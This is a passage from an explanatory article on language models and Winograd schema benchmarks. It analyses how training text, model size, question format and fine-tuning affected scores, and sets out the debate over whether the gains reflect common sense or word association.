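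Both kinds of model were most accurate when trained on STORIES. On WSC273, the word-level model scored 62.6% and the character-level model scored 57.9%, compared with 51.3% for the earlier character-level model. Together, the two gains are reasonable evidence that the choice of text mattered, though neither would be convincing alone. Trinh and Le also compared ensembles of ten models. Among ensembles trained on a single corpus, the one trained on STORIES did best, followed by the Gutenberg books, with LM-1-Billion last. An ensemble trained on a mixture of corpora beat them all.

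Trinh and Le concluded that diversity of text is important. The evidence for this is weaker, since the mixed ensemble scored 61.5% on WSC273, resolving three fewer sentences correctly than a single model trained on STORIES. The models for different corpora also shared some training, because Trinh and Le saved time by first training models on LM-1-Billion and then reusing parts of them when training on Common Crawl, SQuAD and Gutenberg.

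Radford and colleagues collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, rather than choose text to suit a test. The karma was a rough sign that other people found the link worthwhile. This left about eight million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2's score of 70.7% shows that a general collection could support a better score than any that Trinh and Le obtained with STORIES, although GPT-2 also had a different design.

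The new network design was probably not enough by itself to raise the scores. GPT-2 is a transformer, as are BERT and GPT-3. Trinh and Le had also trained a transformer, on Wikipedia, but it scored only 54.1% on WSC273.

GPT-2 can be compared more closely with the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which has nearly the same design. The GPT-3 model is slightly smaller but scored 76.9%, against 70.7% for GPT-2. Its training text was much broader, with 60% coming from filtered web pages and the rest from Reddit-linked pages, books and Wikipedia. The scores differ by 17 sentences, so the comparison suggests that the broader training text helped but does not prove it.

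How a model learns from its text may also matter. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) compares the same GPT-3 model with DeBERTa, a masked language model of similar size. DeBERTa did consistently better on a group of tasks that included Winograd schemas and WinoGrande.

### Model size

The GPT-3 series provides the cleanest evidence on the effect of model size. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text for 300 billion tokens each, and scored them all in the same way. Their WSC273 scores, from smallest model to largest, were 66.3%, 72.9%, 74.7%, 76.9%, 82.4%, 85.7%, 87.9% and 88.3%.

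Increasing model size alone raised accuracy by 22 points, or 60 sentences, if we count the extra computation that larger models need as part of their size. The first tenfold increase, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, added 10.6 points, and the next, to 13 billion, added another 11. The last step, to 175 billion, added only one more correct answer. By then the models were close to human accuracy, and flawed questions left less room for improvement.

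The models had more room to improve on WinoGrande, where humans score 94%. The smallest model scored 52.0%, barely above chance, the 13-billion-parameter model 67.9%, and the largest 70.2%. The gain from the 13-billion-parameter model to the largest was again the smallest relative to the increase in size, even though both scores were far below the human level. The gains therefore cannot have slowed only because the models were approaching human performance.

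Parameter counts are a poor guide to scores when models have different designs. Trinh and Le's word-level models stored 1,024 numbers for each of 800,000 words, so each model's input table alone held more than 800 million parameters. The smallest GPT-3 model had 125 million in total and still got seven more sentences right than the fourteen-model ensemble. A word-level model uses only a small part of its table for any one sentence, so these parameters contribute little. The GPT-3 model also benefited from a newer design and different training text, but we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed.

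### The form of the question

Researchers can also raise a score by asking the same question in a different way. SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, turned schemas into yes-or-no questions about whether the pronoun in a sentence refers to a given noun phrase. The best score was about 64%, which a program could match by always giving the more common answer, until RoBERTa reached 89% in 2019.

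RoBERTa's developers had also changed the format. They adapted the gap-filling method that Kocijan's team had used with BERT, and chose the candidate with the higher score. In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested how much of the jump came from this change. They fine-tuned the same pretrained models in six formats, from yes-or-no to gap-filling, with 60 training runs for each.

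Moving from the yes-or-no format to the gap-filling one raised accuracy on the validation set (the problems used to check progress during training) by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 points for BERT. This is partly because a yes-or-no system has to learn how plausible a candidate must be before the answer is "yes", and SuperGLUE has only 554 training problems to learn this from. A system that compares candidates doesn't need this threshold. Liu and colleagues estimated that the multiple-choice framing alone added 2 to 6 points. The gap-filling format also reuses the part of the network that already predicts hidden words, instead of training a new classifier from scratch.

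The effect looks smaller in Liu and colleagues' test results. On the 146 test sentences, the six formats scored from 67% to 86% with RoBERTa. The gap-filling format scored highest, but the original yes-or-no format was only six points behind. Each score came from combining the five best models in that format. Individual runs ranged from guessing level to the best result then known, and many went badly. A good format therefore seems to have made training succeed more often, but to have had less effect on the best score a researcher could get from many runs.

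All six formats involve fine-tuning, so none of these figures measures ranking alone. They are still relevant because ranking, like the most successful format, compares candidates and uses the model's original predictions. Some of the difference between ranking and older trained systems may come from ranking's more favourable format. But the benefit varies by test. On WinoGrande, adding multiple choice without the other changes did not help.

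The researchers could change the form of GPT-3's input without further training by placing solved examples before the test sentence. On WSC273 this made almost no difference. Accuracy was 88.3% with no examples, 89.7% with one and 88.6% with several. On WinoGrande, accuracy rose from 70.2% with no examples to 73.2% with one and 77.7% with up to 50. The WinoGrande gain is too large to be sampling error, but a model could learn something about the test as well as its format from 50 examples. The scores without examples are therefore the right ones to compare with GPT-2's.

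### Fine-tuning and the learning curves

Fine-tuning helped the masked models of 2019. BERT scored 61.8% on WSC273 when Zhou and colleagues used it to rank whole sentences, and it reached 72.5% after fine-tuning. Elazar and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on WinoGrande and got 89.7%. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa scored 73.9% on the sentences that fit their format, which hides the special word. Both comparisons change the scoring method as well as the training, so the gains of roughly 11 and 16 points only approximate the effect of fine-tuning.

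Elazar and colleagues argued that progress on schemas was "mostly due to the use of supervision", meaning training on labelled problems. They considered this a poor way to acquire common sense because there are too many everyday facts for any training set to cover. One WSC273 sentence describes a large ball that crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel. A WinoGrande training problem about steel being harder than wood might help a model with that sentence, but it wouldn't teach the model anything about styrofoam.

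Elazar and colleagues measured the effect of supervision by fine-tuning three masked models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on up to 16,000 WinoGrande problems. They averaged three runs at each training size and plotted pair accuracy, which counts a pair only if the model solves both twins. The models solved between 10% and 20% of pairs after training on 100 problems. After training on 16,000, BERT solved 39%, RoBERTa 53% and ALBERT 64%. After an early jump for ALBERT, each further gain took thousands of problems. Elazar and colleagues concluded that these models had learned no commonsense reasoning in pretraining and were slowly acquiring some from the labelled data.

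The published single accuracies complicate this reading. BERT's pair accuracy rose by 28 points between 100 and 16,000 problems, but its single accuracy rose only from 53.5% to 54.9%. If both figures cover the same pairs, BERT got exactly one twin right in more than 80% of pairs at 100 problems, while at 16,000 it got both right in 39% and both wrong in 30%. So training made BERT change its answer between twins much more often, but hardly made it better at choosing the correct candidate. ALBERT, however, improved on both measures, and its single accuracy rose from 58.2% to 76.8%.

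RoBERTa's curve is too erratic to show a steady effect of supervision. Its single accuracy was 59.7% with 6,000 problems, 50.4% with 8,000 and 62.9% with 10,000. This looks like the unreliable training that Liu and colleagues found. Elazar and colleagues used the same settings throughout, so failed runs may explain some of the slow progress.

They also raised another explanation for ALBERT's early jump. A model might already have learned in pretraining that steel is hard, and need only a few hundred examples to learn how to apply such facts to a schema. In that case, fine-tuning would be drawing out existing knowledge, and a steep early rise would be evidence of that knowledge.

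GPT-3 is the best test of their conclusion because it scored 88.3% on WSC273 without any fine-tuning, within five sentences of RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande. It also does well when a pair counts as solved only if both sentences are correct. Even if each of its 32 errors fell in a different pair, GPT-3 would still have solved 104 of the 136 pairs, or 76%. A model guessing each sentence independently would solve 25%.

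Elazar and colleagues called GPT-3's results impressive but advised caution, because its training text contained some of the schemas. This objection is weaker for WinoGrande, because OpenAI checked for overlap with the training text and found no sign of a problem there. GPT-3 scored 70.2% on WinoGrande's 1,267 development problems, more than 15 standard errors above chance. General pretraining had therefore taught the model something useful for these problems, whether common sense or subtler patterns of wording.

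Model size helps reconcile the two sets of results. The models in the learning curves had between 223 and 335 million parameters. The GPT-3 model closest to them in size, with about 350 million, scored 52.1% on WinoGrande without examples, which is also near chance. Elazar and colleagues were largely right that models of that size needed supervision to score well on WinoGrande. They were wrong to extend this to progress on schemas in general, because much larger models made a great deal of progress without supervision.

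### Ranking scores in 2026

Developers still routinely use ranking to test base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to be assistants. Many run it with the Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source testing program. *Features as Rewards* (2026) lists WinoGrande among the tests that the harness scores by probability, with five solved examples and no chat formatting. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) uses no examples and explains that the harness does not score the candidate word itself as a continuation, which is consistent with partial scoring.

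Such results should be kept separate from those of models that write out their reasoning before answering. A reasoning model can compare the candidates over many sentences and correct itself, and it has usually been trained extensively to answer questions. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show which of two substituted sentences its pretrained version would have given a higher probability.

Small base models still do badly. *HobbyLM* (2026) reports a score of 52.4% on WinoGrande for a model with about a billion parameters, with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the model may be no better than guessing. Evidently the ranking method produces high scores only if the model has learned something that helps.

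*Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) reports scores for five models of about 1.7 billion parameters at two stages of training. They scored between 51.9% and 55.9% after 48 billion tokens, and between 54.7% and 58.6% after 100 billion. The average gain was about two points. Any one model's gain could be sampling error, but all five improved, which suggests that more training text helps a little even when model size stays fixed.

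Larger open models do better. *Think Twice* (2026) compares base models of up to about 12 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Olmo 3, using identical prompts and scoring. Their WinoGrande scores range from 61% to 71%. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 64.5% with 6.7 billion parameters, 67.9% with 13 billion and 70.2% at full size. If the scoring is similar, the best of the 2026 models match the full GPT-3 with at most about a fifteenth of its parameters. But they score only a few points higher than GPT-3 models of their own size, even though language models improved greatly at most other tasks in those six years.

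Errors in WinoGrande explain little of the remaining gap to human accuracy. While translating the English test set for *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) found that 89 of its 1,767 problems, or 5%, were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Flaws on that scale could make it hard to score above 95%, but a base model at 71% also gets many problems without these flaws wrong.

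## Three views of what the gain shows

The best probability-ranking score on WSC273 rose from 61.5% or a little more in 2018 to 88.3% in 2020, but researchers disagree about what the models had to learn to get there. Some think that language models pick up common sense from text and that ranking reveals it. Others attribute most of the gain to flaws in the test and in how people score it. A third group, which includes two of the test's three original authors, accepts that the models can resolve the pronouns but considers this weak evidence of common sense.

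### Models learn common sense from text

Trinh and Le reasoned that text records what people know, so a model trained to predict text will learn some of that knowledge. Word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned by predicting neighbouring words, could already complete analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" Schemas depend on more context than analogies do, so Trinh and Le turned to language models, which use all the preceding words.

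The best argument for their view is that predicting words well requires some information about the situations they describe. Suppose a model has read "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too" and must guess the next word. "Big" is a much better guess than "small". If the sentence had repeated "the suitcase" instead, "small" would be the better guess. To get both right, the model needs some information about fitting. The same information improves its predictions in stories about packing, parking and moving furniture, so training favours models that acquire it. Ranking then uses this information without training on labelled schemas, from which the model could have learned the answers instead. This view also explains why larger models trained on more text do better.

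*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument about everyday events. After "Donna used the shampoo to wash her filthy", a reader expects "hair" rather than "car" because people usually wash hair with shampoo. A model that has learned this will predict the next word better.

Trinh and Le also looked for direct evidence in their models' decisions. They compared the two substituted sentences one word at a time, using this ratio:

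q_t = P(w_t | earlier words, with the correct candidate) / P(w_t | earlier words, with the wrong candidate)

Here w_t is the word at position t. Q is the product of the ratios for all the scored words, and the model answers correctly when Q is above 1. Suppose the ratios in the trophy sentence are 1.0 for "is", 1.1 for "too" and 2.5 for "big". Then Q is 2.75, and nearly all of the trophy's advantage comes from "big".

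For each correctly answered question, Trinh and Le took the two words with the highest ratios and checked whether the special word was one of them. When the special word came after the pronoun, it was among the top two in 97 of 133 cases. In a left-to-right model, words before the pronoun always have a ratio of 1, because the model scores them before it reaches the candidate that replaces the pronoun. For schemas whose special word comes before the pronoun, Trinh and Le therefore used six models trained on text in reverse word order. These models scored 58.2% on WSC273, and the special word was among the top two in 18 of 45 cases. The combined figure is 115 of 178, or 65%. Trinh and Le took this as a strong sign of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge".

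They do not say how often random picks would find the special word, and the rate could be quite high because few words follow the pronoun. Only three follow it in the trophy sentence, so two random picks include "big" two times in three. Four follow it in "The drain is clogged with hair. It has to be cleaned," so the rate is one half. Six follow it in "because he was eager to speak it fluently", so the rate is one third. Counting the full stop as a word would lower these rates somewhat. The 97 of 133, or 73%, is probably better than random picking, but much less impressive than it first appears.

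Random picking is also too weak a baseline. Words like "is" and "too" are about equally likely after either candidate, so the highest ratio will tend to fall on a more informative word, such as an adjective. Davis also noticed in 2015 that the special word is unusually often at or near the end of the sentence. A rule that always picked the final two words might do as well as the models, but Trinh and Le did not report trying one.

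The reversed models' 18 of 45 is harder to judge because the number of words before the pronoun varies. "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset" has five, but a schema about whether a sack of potatoes or the bag of flour beneath it had to be moved first has thirteen. Two random picks would include a particular word 40% of the time if there were five to choose from, the same rate as the reversed models, but only 15% of the time if there were thirteen.

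A larger problem, which a better baseline would not fix, is that the ratio shows where a preference arises but not why. A model that had learned only that racecars are fast would also have a high ratio at "fast" in the racecar sentence from the designers' list of flawed schemas. The analysis is consistent with Trinh and Le's view, but would look much the same if the models relied on word association.

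### The test is easier than it looks

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) concluded in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* that problems with the experiments explained most of the recent gains, though a small portion was real progress. They looked for explanations for the scores other than common sense, and asked whether the results would hold for sentences outside the test.

One problem was that word association could solve some of the sentences. The designers had tried to exclude these, but nobody had checked systematically. Trichelair and colleagues had people look for them and found 37 in WSC273. One describes a tree crashing through a roof and ends "Now, I have to get it repaired", and people usually repair roofs rather than trees. The schemas were also predictable in structure. Many consist of two clauses joined by "because", and a system built around that pattern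 may fail when the wording changes in ways that would not confuse a person.

Trichelair and colleagues also examined SWAG, a test in which a program reads a short description and picks the most plausible of four endings. People wrote the correct endings, and a language model produced the wrong ones. A fine-tuned BERT scored 80.9% on the full test and 70.0% when it was given only the endings. Guessing would give 25%, so about 45 of the 56 points above chance required no understanding of the situation. Winograd schemas have no machine-written answers, so they cannot have this particular flaw. But the result shows that much of a high score on a commonsense test can come from something other than common sense.

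Elazar and colleagues developed the argument further in 2021, giving three explanations for the apparent progress: lenient scoring, leftover cues in the test sentences, and knowledge that models picked up from large training sets. In their conference slides, they argue that a model that gets only one twin right did not really understand the question. They therefore preferred pair accuracy, on which a rule that ignores the special word scores zero.

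To look for leftover cues, Elazar and colleagues deleted both candidates from each sentence, or kept only the part containing the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". No person could reliably answer such a question, so if a trained model still does better than chance, the remaining words must contain cues to the answer. They argued that this kind of check is necessary because annotators notice only the more obvious associations, and a model can pick up correlations they would miss.

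The argument depends heavily on these hidden cues. A program that solved all 37 associative sentences and guessed the rest would score about 57%, which matches Trinh and Le's single word-level model but is far below GPT-3. If association explains most of the later gain, it must be much subtler than the association in those 37 sentences. The test's flaws also stayed the same while scores rose, so this view requires newer models to have become better at exploiting them.

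The claim about training data covers both fine-tuning data and pretraining text. Elazar and colleagues mainly meant fine-tuning on thousands of labelled schemas, and they conclude in their slides that progress came from data and not from better language models. The GPT-3 results show that fine-tuning cannot explain the gain in ranking, which uses no labelled schemas. However, pretraining text may contain the test sentences, and a model could then do well partly because it has memorized them.

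The sceptical reading is still common. In 2025, Ojastu and colleagues wrote that fine-tuned networks had solved the challenge without any particular advance in commonsense reasoning. Both systems they cited were fine-tuned, so their remark does not settle what the ranking results show.

### The test is a poor proxy for common sense

Kocijan and colleagues, who include the test's co-designers Davis and Morgenstern, accept that large language models do very well at resolving pronouns. But they now consider two of the designers' original assumptions false. The designers had assumed that a system able to solve schemas would have a reasonable amount of commonsense knowledge and be able to reason with it, and that it could behave intelligently in the broader sense Turing had in mind.

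They illustrate the gap with the trophy sentence. If an object doesn't fit in a container, it won't fit in a smaller one either. People use that fact to understand the sentence, follow a story about packing, plan how to load a container, or program a robot to do the loading. They also use it metaphorically, as when they talk about fitting data into computer memory. A model might learn enough about language to resolve "it" and still be unable to do any of these other things. In that case, its success on the sentence may not even be a step towards general common sense.

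Several people had warned the designers about this. On 5 February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would lead to "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the puzzles without solving the problem of understanding. He liked Winograd's example but considered it one type among thousands, and he feared that a prize would draw engineers towards tricks for this narrow task. That April, the language researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his fine-tuned BERT system.

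Kocijan and colleagues say that these critics turned out to be right. That seems fair for fine-tuning, where researchers trained models specifically on schema-like problems, but it is less clear for probability ranking. Nobody built GPT-2 or GPT-3 to resolve pronouns, and both did well at it after learning to predict general text. Hofstadter expected narrow tricks, but the models that did well at ranking were also useful for many other language tasks.

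The authors had imagined how a person would solve a schema, for example by knowing that paying for someone's education is generous and that the recipient should be grateful, and assumed that a machine would need the same knowledge and reasoning. They now say they were wrong to infer the method from the task, because computers may solve a problem quite differently from people.

This is a considerable change for Davis. In 2015, he wrote that if statistical techniques were enough to resolve pronouns, he would be ready to believe that they were enough for intelligence generally, though he thought it extremely unlikely that they would be. When they succeeded, he and his co-authors gave up the link between pronouns and intelligence instead of accepting the conclusion. Hofstadter and others had questioned that link long before any program did well, which answers a critic who might call this moving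 the goalposts.

One remedy, proposed in 2013 by Charles Ortiz, who later helped to run the 2016 competition, and others, was to make programs explain their answers. Davis objected that even people explain such simple judgements poorly. Asked why the sack of potatoes had to be moved first, many would just say that it was on top and that the other answer wouldn't make sense. He thought a program might fake that kind of explanation more easily than it could find the right answer. Kocijan and colleagues still think that not requiring explanations made the test easier to defeat, though they admit that if explanations had been required, they would probably be writing about how hard they were to mark.

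Their position could mean that models can resolve pronouns without any commonsense knowledge, which contradicts Trinh and Le. It could also mean that a model may know that small things fit into large ones but be able to use that knowledge only to resolve pronouns. Kocijan and colleagues suggest this second possibility for fine-tuned models in particular. In that case, Trinh and Le could be right about the trophy sentence and wrong to conclude much from it. Kocijan and colleagues were writing in 2022, and their doubts about how consistently language models can reason with common sense concern the systems of that time.

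### Whether association and knowledge exclude each other

Much of this disagreement rests on the assumption that a model has either knowledge or only statistics. Michael questioned that assumption in *The Theory of Correlation Formulas and Their Application to Discourse Coherence*, before language models did well on schemas. He distinguished needing world knowledge from needing axioms, which are facts written out in a formal language. He wrote that if schemas require world knowledge, as their designers argued, then a statistical system that solves them must have it. The reasoning is valid, but Kocijan and colleagues avoid the conclusion by rejecting the premise that schemas require world knowledge.

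Michael also worked on an account that describes what a solver needs to know in terms of probability. Bailey, Harrison and colleagues, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge and Reasoning about Correlation*, proposed in 2015 that the right answer makes the two parts of a sentence support each other. Learning that the councilmen refused a permit makes it more plausible that they feared violence, and the reverse is also true. If F and G stand for the two statements, the condition is:

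P(F | G) > P(F), or equivalently P(F and G) > P(F) × P(G)

For the trophy sentence ending in "small", they start from the commonsense rule that "x fits into y" is correlated with "y is large". If two statements are correlated, so are their negations, so "the trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase" is correlated with "the suitcase is not large". Another rule treats "not large" as "small", so the answer is the suitcase. For "big", they replace the first rule with one linking "x fits into y" to "x is small", and the answer becomes the trophy. When the clauses are joined by "although", they must be negatively correlated. In "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", Pete's success makes his envy less likely, so "he" is Pete.

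Bailey and colleagues examined 100 schema sentences and found positive correlation in 64 and negative correlation in eight. They wrote the commonsense rules for each worked example by hand, and regarded acquiring such rules automatically as a major unsolved problem. Their account therefore explains how knowledge could justify an answer, but not how a machine would acquire that knowledge. A language model might acquire it from text. The model's knowledge would then consist of probabilities, so calling it statistical would not be an objection.

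Partial scoring is related to this account. If A is the text before the pronoun, c the candidate and B the continuation, we can split the partial score into two terms:

log P(B | A, c) = log P(B | c) + log [ P(B | A, c) / P(B | c) ]

P(B | c) is the probability of the continuation after the candidate, without the earlier clause. The first term therefore measures how well "is too big" goes with "the trophy" in general. The second measures how much the earlier clause raises or lowers that probability, which is close to what Bailey and colleagues mean by correlation. In the racecar sentence, the first term alone may give the right answer. In a well-designed schema, the first term should be about equal for the two candidates, so the answer depends on the second.

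The comparison is inexact because Bailey and colleagues described a listener's beliefs about events, while a language model estimates the probability of text, and people don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen. The two terms still distinguish a link between words from a relation between described situations.

Plain co-occurrence, or how often words appear near each other, does not reflect who does what to whom. It cannot distinguish "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", because both contain the same words. Kauf and colleagues used such pairs to test five pretrained models, including BERT, GPT-2 and the 30-billion-parameter MPT. A model was right if it gave the plausible sentence the higher score. In some pairs, swapping the nouns usually made the event impossible. In others, both nouns referred to people or animals, and swapping them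 only made the event unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

| What scored the sentences | Impossible after the swap (128 pairs) | Unlikely after the swap (129 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| Five pretrained language models | 93–98% | 74–84% |
| A model of which nouns typically fill each role | 90% | About chance |
| A small language model trained on a million words | 80% | About chance |
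| Association of the verb with its subject and object | 66% | About chance |

The second column of scores is more relevant to schemas. A program can reject the laptop as a buyer by learning that buyers are usually people, which is the kind of selectional restriction that the designers banned. It can't reject the boy as a tutor that way. On pairs of this second kind, most of the simpler methods did no better than chance. The language models did much better, so they had learned something about roles that those methods missed. But they still did much worse than people, and their scores were less consistent when Kauf and colleagues replaced the words with near-synonyms.

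Word association can still override this knowledge. In Michaelov and colleagues' parking-ticket pairs, related words like "brake" misled even the best models, although the impossible endings broke the same rule about living and non-living things that Kauf and colleagues' models had handled almost perfectly. Michaelov and colleagues also followed ten models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through their training. Accuracy improved on the other comparisons but never rose above chance on these pairs, and the larger models tended to get worse on them as training went on. In the statistical analysis, relatedness, typicality and word frequency each affected the results independently.

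Relying on related words is often sensible because they usually make better continuations. The two sets of results suggest that a model's probabilities combine information about roles with looser association, and that either can decide a particular comparison. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) takes a similar position from a more philosophical angle. It describes the causal relations that models have learned as linguistic associations, but still calls the result commonsense knowledge, though without grounding in experience.

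### Where the views disagree

If both kinds of information affect the scores, we need to know how much each contributes to success on schemas. That depends partly on whether models can solve most sentences using only a link between one candidate and the nearby words. If they can, accuracy should fall towards chance once researchers remove the sentences with such a link, whereas most of the models' advantage over chance should remain if they have learned facts about fitting, lifting and thanking.

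Changing the special word provides another test. When "big" becomes "small", a model that has learned why objects fail to fit should switch its answer from the trophy to the suitcase, while a model that ranks one candidate higher for some other reason will often choose it in both versions of the sentence.

Familiar wording matters because the published schemas have been online for years. A model that has partly memorized them should do worse on new schemas or on old ones with harmless changes, such as different names. Someone who understood the original sentences would have little trouble with either.

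These three tests bear mainly on the dispute between Trinh and Le and the critics of the test. Even if a model passed all three, Kocijan and colleagues could still be right that schemas are a poor proxy. Their view depends on whether models that do well on schemas also do well on other tasks that require the same everyday knowledge, such as following a story about packing or planning how to load a van.

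## Whether word association alone finds the answer

Trichelair and colleagues sorted the 273 sentences of WSC273 by whether the words near the pronoun have an obvious link to one candidate. Researchers can use this split to test how much language models depend on such links.

### Sentences that give the answer away

Three people sorted the sentences. For each one, they saw only the two candidates and the clause containing the pronoun. For the sentence about the tree that crashed through a roof, they saw "the tree", "the roof" and "get it repaired". They marked a sentence as associative if one candidate was strongly linked to the clause, as the roof is here, and the other was not. Another associative sentence is "I'm sure that my map will show this building; it is very famous", because people associate fame with buildings more than with maps.

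One schema with no obvious word association describes a gathering where most people prefer the oatmeal cookies to the chocolate chip ones, and the speaker concludes that "we should make more of them". Someone who reads only that clause has no reason to think "them" refers to one kind of cookie rather than the other.

All three people marked 37 sentences as associative, and they disagreed about 42 others. Trichelair and colleagues counted only the 37 as associative, then compared several ranking systems' accuracy on those sentences with their accuracy on the other 236.

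| System | 37 associative sentences | 236 other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One recurrent model | 73.0% | 51.7% |
| Ten recurrent models | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| Fourteen recurrent models | 83.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters, partial scoring | 78.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters, partial scoring | 91.9% | 65.7% |

Every system did much better on the associative sentences, so association clearly helps. But all except the single recurrent model also beat chance on the non-associative ones. Trinh and Le's ensemble of fourteen models got 143 of those 236 right, 25 more than expected from guessing, a difference of over three standard errors. On the associative sentences it beat guessing by only 12 or 13, so about two thirds of its total advantage came from the non-associative sentences.

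Most of the improvement between systems also came from sentences outside the associative group. They made up 33 of the 40 additional sentences that the larger GPT-2 model solved compared with the single recurrent model.

The expected score of a program that solved these 37 sentences and guessed the rest is:

(37 + 236/2) / 273 = 155 / 273 = 56.8%

The fourteen-model ensemble scored 63.7%, and GPT-3 scored 88.3%, or 241 of 273 sentences. Even if GPT-3 solved all 37 associative sentences, it must have solved at least 204 of the other 236, or 86%.

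### How much subtler links would have to explain

The three annotators may have missed some links. Kocijan and colleagues point out that a cue can be a whole phrase. In one schema sentence, Joe has sold his house and bought another, and "he will be moving out of it on Thursday". When they searched Google in 2021, the result count was 481,000 for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house". A language model trained on many such phrases could choose the old house without working out what a sale involves.

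GPT-3 answered 241 sentences correctly, 86 more than the 155 in the calculation above. Guessing would get half of the remaining 236 sentences right, so each one with a reliable cue adds only half a correct answer to the expected score. For association to explain all 86 additional correct answers, about 172 of the 236 sentences, or 73%, would need a cue that reliably pointed to the right candidate.

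This explanation becomes more plausible for the early models if the 42 disputed sentences are also counted as associative. A program that solved all 79 associative and disputed sentences and guessed on the rest would score 64.5%, slightly more than the fourteen-model ensemble. GPT-3 would still need reliable cues in about two thirds of the other 194 sentences, where all three annotators looked for a strong link and found none. Such cues could exist, but they would have to be both common and hard for people to notice.

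### A program that only counts words

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, tested how well word association works alone. They counted how often words occurred together within a six-word window in the two collections of text used to train BERT. They used these counts to calculate the PMI between each candidate and the special word, and chose the candidate with the higher value. This measure is cruder than the conditional PMI behind partial scoring because it leaves out the rest of the sentence.

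The program got 54.4% of the 285 sentences in WSC285 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in thirteen. The pretrained models BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, without fine-tuning, scored 61.8%, 64.6% and 69.8% on the same sentences. The program did almost as well as these models on the associative sentences, but on the rest it was at chance while they were above it.

Counting words worked where the annotators had seen a link and failed elsewhere, which supports their sorting. The results also show that the language models were using something beyond the co-occurrence of single words. However, the results do not rule out subtler associations, because this program could never detect a cue like "moving out of his old house". The program also has little information to use when the candidates are arbitrary names such as Joan and Susan.

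Abdou and colleagues wrote that the success of Trinh and Le's ensemble came mainly from the associative sentences. The counts above do not support this for the fourteen-model ensemble, although the associative sentences accounted for about half of the ten-model ensemble's advantage over guessing.

### Questions with parts removed

Elazar and colleagues checked for leftover cues with two controls. One deletes both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other keeps only the part of the sentence that contains the pronoun, which they found by splitting at punctuation and words such as "because" and "but".

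The model still received "the trophy" and "the suitcase" separately as possible answers and had to choose between them. It could use any link between a candidate and the remaining words, but it could not tell which object had failed to fit into the other.

They gave these questions to a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WinoGrande. The table shows single accuracy, then pair accuracy. Independent guesses would score 50% on the first and 25% on the second.

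| What the model read | WSC273 | WSC273 without the 37 associative sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.7% / 79.4% | 89.5% / 79.1% | 71.5% / 58.5% |
| Candidates deleted | 60.7% / 40.4% | 58.1% / 34.4% | 53.1% / 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% / 33.9% | 59.9% / 25.0% | 53.1% / 22.3% |

The WSC273 scores are too far above chance to be luck, so the fragments contain cues. Some cues remain after the associative sentences are removed, as Elazar and colleagues had suspected. WinoGrande seems to have fewer cues. Its single accuracy of 53.1% is only about one and a half standard errors above chance, although the pair accuracy with the candidates deleted suggests that a few remain.

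However, these cues explain only part of the model's success. On WSC273, it scored 40 points above chance when given the full sentence and 15 points above chance when given only the part with the pronoun. Removing the associative sentences barely changed its accuracy on whole sentences. Elazar and colleagues also trained a version that chose candidates with RoBERTa's original word-prediction layer. This version matched the first model's single accuracy on whole sentences, 89.7%, but its pair accuracy fell to 29.8% with the candidates deleted and 22.3% with only the part containing the pronoun. A model can evidently score just as well while relying less on these cues.

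It is also unclear whether every cue is a flaw. In one WSC273 sentence, Sam has broken his ankles and is walking with crutches, and "a month or so from now they should be unnecessary". The model solved both twins of this schema under each control. A person could also choose the crutches from the final clause alone, knowing that crutches are a temporary aid and that people will still need their ankles. This is everyday knowledge about each thing separately, whereas the test's designers wanted readers to relate the two parts of the sentence. In the previous section's formula, the fragment "they should be unnecessary" shows how well the continuation goes with each candidate in general, without the effect of the earlier clause.

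Knowledge of this kind cannot explain the trophy example, which the model also solved under both controls, because trophies and suitcases can both be too large. Elazar and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa had memorized this famous sentence from the web, but luck is another possibility. They put the chance of guessing both twins correctly under both controls at 6.25%, so guessing alone should produce eight or nine such successes among 136 pairs.

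The fine-tuning makes these results harder to apply to probability ranking. RoBERTa was trained on about 40,000 labelled problems and could have learned from them how crowdworkers tend to write the correct answer, whereas a model used for ranking gets no such training. Elazar and colleagues ran these two controls only on fine-tuned models, so we do not know how well GPT-2 or GPT-3 could do with the same fragments.

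### How WinoGrande was built

Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande to find out whether models had acquired common sense or were exploiting accidental cues in WSC273. They thought that even careful writers repeat themselves without noticing, and that a computer could find the patterns in a much larger set.

Crowdworkers earned 40 cents for each pair of twins. To encourage variety, each worker received a random article from WikiHow, a site of practical instructions, and had to use a word from it in both twins. Each twin had to be 15 to 30 words long, and the two had to share at least 70% of their words. Some pairs were about two people of the same gender and others about two objects. Each sentence had a blank in place of the pronoun.

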